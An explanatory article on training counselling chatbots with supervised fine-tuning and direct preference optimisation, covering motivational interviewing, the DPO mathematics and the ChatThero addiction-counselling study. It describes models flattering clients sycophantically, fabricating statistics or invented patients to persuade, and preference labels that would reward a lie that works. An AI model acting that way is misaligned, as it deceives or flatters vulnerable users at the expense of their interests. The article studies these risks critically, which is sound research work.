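# Direct preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning in counselling and persuasive dialogue: gains and risks

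## When does helping a client change become manipulation or flattery?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. Given a conversation, it writes a reply. Some developers train such models to counsel people who are thinking about drinking less or changing some other habit, sometimes in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they give the model examples of good counselling replies and adjust it until it tends to write similar ones. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train it on many preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same conversation, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. This makes the preferred sort of reply more likely relative to the rejected sort. How the model replies therefore depends a good deal on who marks the pairs and what they are looking for.

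One exchange about beer shows the difficulty. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) gave a small open model a statement from a client who denied chugging beers and reported drinking five or six over the evening. The model answered that "five or six beers in one evening can still be binge drinking" and asked how the client felt about that. This keeps binge drinking under discussion and lets the client decide how to respond. After the researchers trained the model on preference pairs that penalised confrontation, it told the same client that this was a good point and that what matters is how the drinking happens, not the total. Pace does matter, so the second answer is not exactly false, but it drops the subject of binge drinking.

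A counsellor could also lecture: "That is far too much and you know it. Think what you are doing to your liver and your family." Or the counsellor could make up a statistic, such as that nine in ten people who drink five beers in an evening are dependent on alcohol within two years. Both replies are easy to fault. Yet the invented statistic might get the client to cut down, and the client might like the agreeable reply best.

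### Motivational interviewing and how raters score it

Chen and colleagues took their setting from motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling style that grew out of work with problem drinkers in the 1980s. Its founders, Miller and Rollnick (2023), define it in *The Mind and Heart When Helping* as a way of talking with people about change that strengthens their own motivation and commitment. They count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving it. They place MI between directing (telling people what to do) and following (listening and going along), and compare the counsellor to a guide whom a traveller hires abroad. The guide doesn't choose the destination but does more than trail behind.

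The method assumes that most people with a drinking problem both want and do not want to change, and counsellors listen for each side. Statements in favour of changing are called change talk, and statements in favour of staying the same are called sustain talk. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a treatment guide from the US government's substance abuse agency, gives "I have to stop drinking" as an example of change talk. The remark about five or six beers is an example of sustain talk. The guide cites studies in which more sustain talk went with worse results and more change talk with better ones. These associations don't show that change talk causes change, because clients who were going to change anyway would presumably use more of it.

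The counsellor's main tool is reflection, which means offering a guess at what the client meant. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said. A complex one adds the feeling or meaning behind it, and a double-sided one states both sides of the client's ambivalence. SAMHSA's counsellor, speaking to a pregnant smoker who has failed to quit, first mentions her fear of failing and then her wish for a healthy baby, so that the reason for changing comes last. The counsellor should not argue, because a client who hears the case for change tends to argue against it.

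CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, describes "rolling with resistance" as accepting a person's reluctance and exploring it instead of opposing it. Chen and colleagues name two opposite ways to get this wrong. A counsellor can capitulate, dropping the question of change to keep the client comfortable, or confront, pursuing change by arguing, warning or giving orders. Miller and Rollnick have since come to think the word "resistance" unhelpful because, as SAMHSA explains, what looks like stubbornness in the client is ordinary ambivalence together with a reaction to the counsellor's behaviour.

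Trained raters use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code to judge whether a session was MI at all. Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, recommend that the rater take a random twenty-minute segment and give four overall scores from 1 to 5, for cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. The rater also counts specific acts, such as questions, reflections, and statements that the choice belongs to the client. "Good" practice means, among other things, an average of 4 on the overall scores and two reflections for every question. Moyers and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds rest on expert opinion. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026), in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, add that several studies found that clients responded as MI theory predicts even when practitioners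 fell short of the thresholds.

The two acts that count against the counsellor are Confront and Persuade. Confront includes warning, shaming and moralising, so the lecture is an example of it. Persuade covers open attempts to change the client's mind with logic, facts or advice, unless the counsellor has permission or makes plain that the client may ignore the advice. The manual's examples of Persuade include "Continuing to drink at these levels can really harm your liver", and its examples of Confront include telling a client that their weekly total far exceeds social drinking. By this standard the binge-drinking reply is closer to counting against the counsellor than it first appears, and it is acceptable largely because it ends with a question. The agreeable reply does not count as an affirmation because it merely agrees with the client, whereas an affirmation has to pick out a real strength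 or effort of theirs.

The invented statistic is harder to catch. The manual's distinction between neutral information and persuasion rests mostly on tone and pressure, and a rater in doubt must choose neutral information. A rater who did not know the figure was false could therefore code it as neutral information.

The MITI also measures the counsellor rather than the client. Its short format leaves out the client's change talk, according to *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a summary from CASAA, the New Mexico research centre that hosts the manual. Moyers and colleagues tell raters not to mark a clinician down because a client offered no change talk despite the clinician's efforts.

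In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the therapist and client look for thoughts that feed the problem ("I can't get through a party sober"), test them against evidence, and practise other ways of acting, often with exercises between sessions. The therapist teaches more than an MI counsellor does and questions the client's beliefs more openly. The two are compatible, and Miller and Rollnick report that practitioners now mostly use MI alongside other treatments, and that it became a way of delivering cognitive and behavioural ones. But a rater using only the MITI might well mark down sound CBT for its teaching, so there is no single rubric for good counselling.

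### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly, as influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person can, in theory, resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, a special case of manipulation, plants false beliefs. Put simply, manipulation works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons the person can assess.

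El-Sayed and colleagues separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Rational persuasion does no harm as a process, but its outcome can be harmful. For example, sound arguments may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. Manipulation, on many accounts, wrongs a person even when things turn out well, because it bypasses their judgement. So an invented statistic is manipulative even if the client drinks less because of it. Following the philosopher Robert Noggle, they allow that other moral considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

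This line differs from the one in the MITI manual. A true and relevant warning about the liver is rational persuasion, but a MITI rater marks it against the counsellor. MI's founders think such warnings tend to backfire, but that is a claim about what works and about respect for the client, and it doesn't make the warning dishonest. A model may therefore score badly on MI just for giving unwelcome facts.

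Sycophancy, as El-Sayed and colleagues use the word, is a model's habit of shifting its answers towards the user's view whether or not that view is correct. Counselling calls for something slightly wider: agreeing with or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. The reply about pace shows why. Little in it is untrue, and it still fails a client who may have come for help with drinking. (Chen and colleagues are careful not to equate capitulation with sycophancy, though in this reply the two look much alike.)

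Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues list it among the ways of building trust and rapport, which honest persuaders also rely on. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes it, along with fabrication, in a list of fifteen manipulation strategies. The study tested thirteen models in 1,000 scripted scenarios with a simulated user. Sycophantic feedback and the fostering of dependence appeared most often where the user wanted emotional support. Hidden instructions gave each model an objective to pursue, so the scores are poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The study's definition of manipulation also requires steering the person towards a predetermined goal, and it is debatable whether being liked is such a goal. It seems better to distinguish the two terms, because sycophancy leaves a client's view unchanged or strengthens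 it, while manipulation usually aims to change it.

### Whose goal is it?

MI is deliberate influence. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, divide it into a technical component and one consisting of empathy and a collaborative spirit. In Gates and colleagues' account of the technical component, the counsellor draws out change talk, which strengthens commitment, and commitment predicts change. A counsellor who does this encourages the client's talk of change and lets the rest fade, often without saying so. SAMHSA even recommends the "amplified reflection". For example, when a client protests that quitting cannabis is impossible because all their friends smoke, the counsellor replies that the client really can't quit, hoping the client will argue back. If covertness is a mark of manipulation, these techniques look uncomfortably close to it.

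The usual defence is that the goal belongs to the client. Chen and colleagues write that persistence in MI is legitimate "precisely because the client chose the goal", and SAMHSA's rule is that "It is not a change goal until the client says so." The defence also holds that the reasons are the client's, because the counsellor draws them out rather than planting them, and the client can correct a wrong reflection. This defence seems right for double-sided reflections, which put two things the client actually said side by side, but it is weaker for amplified reflections, in which the counsellor deliberately overstates the client's view.

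A client's choice of goal does not justify every means of reaching it. For example, a client who has begged for help to stop drinking has not agreed to be told false statistics.

The word "chose" is also a problem, because an ambivalent person has, by definition, not quite chosen yet. Miller and Rollnick write that MI typically begins when the helper sees a beneficial change and the person seems reluctant or uninterested. The MITI does not settle whether the client chose the goal, because the rater must know the change goal before listening to the recording. Its partnership score rewards a counsellor who negotiates goals with the client, but a high rating mainly shows skill in moving towards a designated goal. Moyers and colleagues warn that the MITI is of limited value when the clinician does not want to influence the client in a particular direction.

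Miller and Rollnick admit that people can use some MI skills, and have used them, to get others to do what suits the practitioner. They were dismayed that one book describing MI was titled *Instant Influence: How to Get Anyone to Do Anything—Fast*. Their answer is compassion, by which they mean a commitment to put the interests of the person being helped first. They also say that people are good at sensing clever manipulation, if only unconsciously, but they offer no evidence alongside that claim. Gates and colleagues warn that without this underlying spirit, MI's techniques risk turning into persuasion or manipulation.

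It is hard to rely on the practitioner's intentions as a safeguard when the practitioner is a language model, because SFT and DPO work on the text of replies. A clinic's program built to help patients and a company's program built to keep customers can produce the same warm reflection. The intentions that matter are therefore mostly those of the people who set the training goal and label the preference pairs.

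Some cases are hard even for human counsellors. A court may order treatment for someone who sees no problem with their drinking. SAMHSA advises counsellors to agree an agenda with such a client and look for conflicts between the drinking and the client's own values, since MI fails if the counsellor dwells only on outside pressure. Gates and colleagues discuss how vets might use MI to persuade owners to change how they feed an overweight dog. The owner makes the effort and the dog gets the benefit, so putting the client first is no longer enough to guide the vet.

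Some systems pursue a goal chosen by their operator, such as raising money or shifting opinions on a public question. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not assume that their findings apply to goals that a system imposes. The justification for persuading a client doesn't apply either, because it rests on the permission the client gives by walking into a clinic and asking for help. An honest appeal for donations can still be rational persuasion, but it lacks that permission. Permission also matters in the case of the beer drinker. The binge-drinking reply is part of the counsellor's job if this client came to talk about alcohol, but if the client came about insomnia, the counsellor should probably ask before pressing the point.

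### What a preference label can reward

Anyone building preference pairs has to choose a criterion for preferring one reply to another. A quality label marks the reply that scores higher on a professional rubric such as the MITI. An approval label marks the reply the user liked. An outcome label marks the reply that changed the listener's beliefs, motivation or behaviour.

These could produce three different winners in the beer drinker example. A rater with an MI rubric would probably prefer the reply that asks how the client feels. A client who wanted reassurance would probably prefer to hear "good point", although not every client wants that, and Miller and Rollnick find that people value being properly listened to. If the label depends on whether the client drinks less next month, the reply with the invented statistic might well win.

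Outcome labels record whether the client changed, which is what the client came for, but not how the change was brought about. A lie that works therefore gets the same reward as an honest reason that works, and the labels leave out the harm that El-Sayed and colleagues locate in the process of persuasion. Quality labels do cover the means, but only those included in the rubric, so scoring that concentrates on tone can miss a false number. Approval labels can reward a reply that does the client no good, because the client may sincerely like it.

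Real labels often mix different criteria. A user who rates a reply for "helpfulness" is reporting approval. An AI judge, meaning a language model that scores replies, may reward a counsellor because a simulated client produced more change talk, which is a kind of outcome but far removed from drinking less. The preference pair records only which reply won. If one rater prefers the binge-drinking reply because it respects the client and another prefers it because it rattled the client, the two pairs are identical and have the same effect on the model.

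## How does direct preference optimisation work, and why does supervised fine-tuning come first?

DPO trains a model on thousands of preference pairs, which can lead the model to give nearly everyone a reply that only 60% of labellers preferred.

### Learning from good examples

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Let $x$ be the conversation so far and $y$ a reply. Then $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ after $x$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

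SFT starts from a collection $D$ of conversations with good replies. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the examples in $D$. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and very negative when it is close to 0, so the loss is high when the model assigns the good replies a low probability.

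The supervised fine-tuning loss does not mark any reply as bad, so if the counsellors in the transcripts mostly reflect and occasionally lecture, a model that imitates them well will occasionally lecture too. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be able to identify the misconception without repeating it in half of its answers. They add that people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an expert one.

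### From preferences to a loss

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score replies as human labellers would. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model towards higher scores. DPO aims for the same result without the reward model or this cycle of writing and scoring replies.

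The derivation begins with the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. This assumes that every reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that only the gap between two rewards affects the choice:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \,|\, x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a labeller prefers the first reply, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

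RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the replies that the new model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their output probabilities diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kinds of reply on which the reward is accurate, and makes it less likely to settle on a single high-scoring answer.

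This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into the problem of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a set of probabilities, because its values over all replies do not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that. The expression then equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled denominator, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions match, so the optimal policy (the best possible model, by this measure) is

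$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each reply, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale. The formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply that anyone could write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

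The awkward term, $\log Z(x)$, depends on the conversation but not on the reply. Both replies in a preference pair answer the same conversation, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a labeller's choice in terms of two language models, with no reward model left. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and picks the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is easiest to write by giving each reply an implicit reward:

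$$\hat r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

This measures how much more probable training has made a reply than it was in the reference model. With $y_w$ for the preferred reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\big]$$

### What a training step does

The gradient of a loss gives the direction in which to change the parameters. For DPO it is

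$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,(u_w - u_l)\big]$$

Here $u_w$ is the change in the parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of the preferred reply, and $u_l$ is the same for the rejected reply. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, so the difference $u_w - u_l$ pushes the preferred reply up and the rejected reply down. The $\sigma$ factor sets the strength of that push for each pair. At the start the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls as the preferred reply's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected reply's, and it exceeds one half if the rejected reply has the higher implicit reward. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a cruder method without this weighting, the model's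 text could degenerate.

β determines how soon the training push weakens. At β = 0.1, the weight drops to about a quarter only once the odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one have risen 22,000-fold. At β = 0.5, a sevenfold rise is enough, so smaller values allow larger changes. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. In the summarising test, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained by RLHF. The study's largest models had 6 billion parameters, and its dialogue tests scored only single replies.

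### A 60:40 split

Suppose labellers compare two replies to the client who drank five or six beers, one that validates the client's remark and one that challenges it. If 60% prefer the validating reply, the Bradley-Terry model implies a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405.

Suppose also that the SFT model gives the two replies equally often, and ignore all other replies. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the validating reply by $e^{0.405/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.5 the odds become 2.25 to 1, so the client gets the validating reply about 69% of the time. At β = 0.1 they become nearly 58 to 1, or about 98%. The model would reproduce the labellers' 60:40 split only at β = 1.

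The gradient gives the same result. Sixty per cent of the pairs push the validating reply's probability up and 40% push it down, and these effects cancel when the implicit rewards differ by 0.405. Since β multiplies the log-probabilities, the probabilities have to change a lot to produce that difference when β is small.

These percentages describe the optimum, and developers usually train for a limited number of small steps, so a real model may stop well short of 98%. The shift towards the majority is still worrying if the 40% were right. They might be the experienced clinicians on the panel, and at β = 0.1 clients would rarely hear their view. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that ordinary DPO assumes all labellers have the same preferences, which tilts the model towards the majority. They list several variants that try to protect minority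 views.

### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

In the standard procedure, the SFT model writes two replies to each conversation and labellers choose between them. Without SFT on counselling conversations, both replies might lecture the client, and choosing between them would teach the model little about reflection. SFT makes good counselling replies common enough to appear in the samples. Because the replies are on-policy, meaning they come from the model being trained, the labels also correct mistakes it actually makes.

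SFT also supplies the reference model, and the optimal policy only rescales that model's probabilities. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a reflection to a lecture, but the reference model lectures 99 times for every reflection. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a reflection by about 58, but it still lectures 63% of the time. The reference model matters most when preferences are weak. If 90% of labellers preferred the reflection, the multiplier would be about 3.5 billion, and starting odds of 99 to 1 against a reflection would hardly matter at the optimum.

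*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, from starting points like this one, the DPO loss can fall while the model still favours the rejected reply, because the loss measures improvement over the reference model. For example, if a model went from favouring the rejected reply by 99 to 1 to favouring it by 3 to 1, its loss on that pair would drop from 0.69 to 0.53 at β = 0.1. The gradient also weakens as the model improves on its starting point, so the model may stop improving while it still favours the rejected reply.

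Yang and colleagues' conclusion that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases seems too strong, because by their own equations the best RLHF model would also favour the rejected reply. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, had already proved that the two methods share an optimum whenever the reward-fitting step has a best solution. Even so, a falling loss does not show that the model now prefers good replies, so developers need to read its replies.

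Experiments also support doing SFT first. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO always needed SFT for its best results. Without it, their models rambled and invented whole conversations. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that also found that DPO depends heavily on its SFT starting point.

Developers who lack a suitable SFT model can make one by fine-tuning a model on only the preferred replies in the preference data, as Rafailov and colleagues did for their dialogue test. Others start from a general chat model that its maker has already fine-tuned. β then keeps the trained model close to a general assistant, which may have tendencies unsuited to counselling, such as giving lists of advice.

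### What the loss does not control

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected replies. Suppose that each starts with a probability of 10%, and training lowers these probabilities to 5% and 0.1% respectively. The preferred reply is now 50 times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss has fallen. But the model gives the preferred reply half as often as before, and almost 15 percentage points of probability have moved to replies that no labeller compared.

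Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They gave small models a statement, asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed, and trained on a single prompt at a time. When they trained one of these models, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst stretch of training, averaged over ten runs. Much of that probability moved to "Yes". Sometimes the shift is harmless, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

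Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs whose two replies have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals better than adding an SFT term to the training loss. This matters for counselling models because two samples from the same SFT model may both be gentle reflections that differ by a few words, and a labeller may still have to mark one as preferred. Such pairs are plausible candidates for displacement, though replies that look similar to a reader may not be similar inside the model.

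Researchers have not resolved the problem since. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both replies towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to pairs in which the preference is weak or ambiguous.

A second weakness is that DPO may teach a model little about replies missing from its preference pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO step leaves the probability of a good reply unchanged if the reply never appears in the pairs. The theorem treats replies as separate items, whereas in a real network they share parameters. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a step on one pair also raised the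 probability of paraphrases of the preferred reply, but had a negligible effect on unrelated replies. A counselling model trained on pairs about alcohol may well pick up similar phrasings, but there is less reason to expect it to learn how to respond to a threat of suicide if no pair contains one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, advises against DPO when the pairs cover few of the possible answers.

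Pairs can also contain replies that the model would never write. If training cuts the model's chance of writing a scripted insult from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the loss on that pair at β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.41, but no client would notice any difference. In experiments on general tasks, Pan and colleagues found that improving the preferred replies consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. In one counselling experiment, described in a later section, scripted rejected replies left the model's behaviour unchanged.

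Finally, DPO as these papers use it scores one reply at a time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat preference learning as a single choice in a fixed context, but in a counselling session each reply affects what the client says next. Labellers might prefer each of five warm reflections in a row to a blunter alternative, and the session could still fail to help the client. Labels can account for some later effects if labellers try to judge where a reply will lead, or if developers label it by what happened later in the conversation. Even then, the loss adjusts one reply to one given history. After training, the model's own replies will also produce histories that the labellers never saw.

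### Variants and an alternative

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses a weakness in how DPO uses β. In the 60:40 example, disagreement among the labellers kept the reward gap finite. If every labeller prefers the same reply, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite gap, and a model trained to the DPO optimum never gives the rejected reply, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples often look unanimous even when opinion is divided. In many datasets only one person or AI judge labels each pair, so every pair looks unanimous on its own.

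IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared error:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO sets the same target margin for every pair. Overshooting the target raises the loss, so the model stops widening the margin once it reaches the target. The table compares the optimal share of validating replies under DPO and IPO, again starting with two equally likely replies.

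| Labellers preferring the validating reply | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 98% | 73% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 69% | 55% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 100% | 73% |

IPO is therefore more conservative at the same β. The demonstrations by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used toy problems with three or four possible actions and no language model. IPO doesn't prevent displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed with it too.

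Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single replies marked good or bad, for example with a thumbs up or thumbs down, instead of from pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues named it after the psychologists who proposed, in prospect theory, that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO compares a reply's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, with a reference point $z_0$, which estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the reference model. Training pushes the log-ratios of good replies above $z_0$ and those of bad replies below it. The gains level off far from $z_0$ in either direction, so very hard or very easy examples have little influence. Making all replies of a certain sort more probable also raises $z_0$, so the model has to learn what made the good replies good.

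Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. KTO is convenient for a company with a chat app, because users already rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. However, those ratings only show whether users approved of a reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when labellers disagree about two replies, the optimal KTO model with default settings always gives the one that the majority prefers. In the 60:40 example, the model would validate the client every time.

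In iterative DPO, developers train the model on one set of preference pairs, have it write new replies, label those, and train it again with the same DPO loss. The new labels therefore reflect the model's current mistakes. Online DPO samples new replies at every training step. Both methods need many labels, which usually come from an AI judge or a reward model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of replies to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. Training then makes replies that scored above the group's average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. GRPO uses the size of the scores, whereas DPO uses only which reply was preferred. GRPO therefore needs a reward function that can score any reply the model writes, such as a simulated client's rating of its own motivation to change.

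*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on an 8-billion-parameter chat model. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers to general requests, the model won 27% of the time before further training, 53% after ordinary DPO and 75% after GRPO. Online DPO reached 83% when the replies were refreshed at every training step and 82% when they were refreshed every ten steps. On mathematics problems, the online methods also scored close to one another and ahead of ordinary DPO. A reward model supplied the preferences for the general requests, so the AlpacaEval gains show how well fresh sampling trains a model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

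## How is the two-stage pipeline built for addiction counselling, and what did it achieve?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) built ChatThero, a counsellor for people recovering from addiction, by applying SFT and then ordinary DPO to a small open model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Recordings of real addiction treatment are scarce and sensitive, so they trained the model on invented conversations and tested it on simulated clients. In those tests, ChatThero left the most resistant clients far more motivated to change than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o also wrote the training conversations, ranked the replies and scored the outcomes.

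### Clients made from Reddit posts

The fictional clients were based on posts by 57,471 people on Reddit recovery forums, including r/leaves, which is about giving up cannabis. A language model removed identifying details and summarised each person's behaviour. GPT-4o then wrote fictional profiles covering personality, history of drug use, major life events and likely reasons for using. For example, a profile might describe an impulsive person who has lost a job and smokes to get to sleep.

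GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, played clients at three levels of difficulty. Easy clients accept treatment and cooperate, medium clients are ambivalent and resist guidance, and hard clients are long-term users who distrust clinicians and struggle to resist their urges. But Wang and colleagues instructed the clients to talk with the doctor "to explore ways to stop using drugs", and to say goodbye once they had achieved their goal. So even hard clients began with the goal of stopping, unlike many people sent to treatment by a court or a spouse.

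Between sessions, another program called the environment agent added stressors from a catalogue: invitations from friends who use drugs, pressure at work, or trouble at home. Fixed rules determined how each event changed the client's stored state. For example, time with friends who use drugs made triggers more salient, a long spell of heavy work lowered confidence, and turning down drugs raised it. Once enough stress had built up, the program marked the client as having lapsed.

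The counsellor model received a summary of this state and of recent stressors before each new session. At every turn, the simulated client also supplied a short readout of its craving, confidence and recent lapses. A human counsellor has to find these things out by asking and listening, which is a large part of the skill of MI. A model trained with the readout may do worse with clients who don't provide one.

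### What the model learned to imitate

The dataset contains 60,471 conversations averaging about 46 turns. Wang and colleagues generated them by giving GPT-4o a client profile and asking it to write both sides of a whole conversation, using MI, CBT and other approaches such as relapse prevention and harm reduction. Each session was supposed to build rapport, examine a recent episode of drug use, make a plan, and end on one small commitment with a deadline, such as logging urges for a week or deleting a dealer's number. Filters blocked diagnoses and redirected crises, and the system penalised arguing and giving orders without permission.

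Longer examples covered three to six visits and followed six stages of CBT. In one, a client is tempted to use on Friday nights and tells himself that one time won't hurt. The therapist asks what happened when he acted on that thought before, and he says it never stopped at one. They agree that if the thought comes after eight on a Friday, he will read a reminder on his phone, text his girlfriend and start a five-minute grounding exercise. At later visits the therapist can ask whether the plan worked and change it.

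Human evaluators checked 100 dialogues for obvious faults. They found a lack of empathy in 11% of the synthetic conversations and inappropriate use of strategy in 15%, compared with 5% and 3% of real ones. SFT trained the model to imitate all the synthetic conversations, including those that used strategies badly.

The prompt itself has a different fault. In the example that Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o to follow, a therapist tells a smoker named Mark about earlier clients who also found quitting too steep a climb but succeeded, and about another who described cravings as waves. A human therapist could say this truthfully, but a chatbot that did the same would be inventing patients to give the client hope, which is deception by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if kindly meant. None of the ChatThero replies in the appendix does this, so it is unclear whether the trained model does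 it.

### What the preference labels rewarded

For the DPO stage, Wang and colleagues generated several candidate replies at a point in a conversation, using a list of 18 strategies. GPT-4o ranked the candidates for empathy, clinical relevance, safety and concreteness, and the preference pairs came from these rankings. The SFT model served as the reference model.

They began with pairs from single sessions, then added others from turning points across several sessions, such as a relapse or a new stressor that upset the plan. For the turning-point pairs, GPT-4o also assessed whether the reply used what earlier sessions had established, dealt with the latest stressor and suited the current stage of treatment, and these criteria carried extra weight. If the Friday client lapsed, a reply that went back to his plan would presumably rank above one that only offered sympathy.

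It is not entirely clear who ranked the replies. The main text names GPT-4o, but the appendix also contains instructions for licensed therapists. The therapists could pick the better reply, discard the pair if neither was better, or write their own if both were unacceptable. A reply written by a therapist became the preferred one, and both originals became rejected ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how many pairs, if any, came from therapists.

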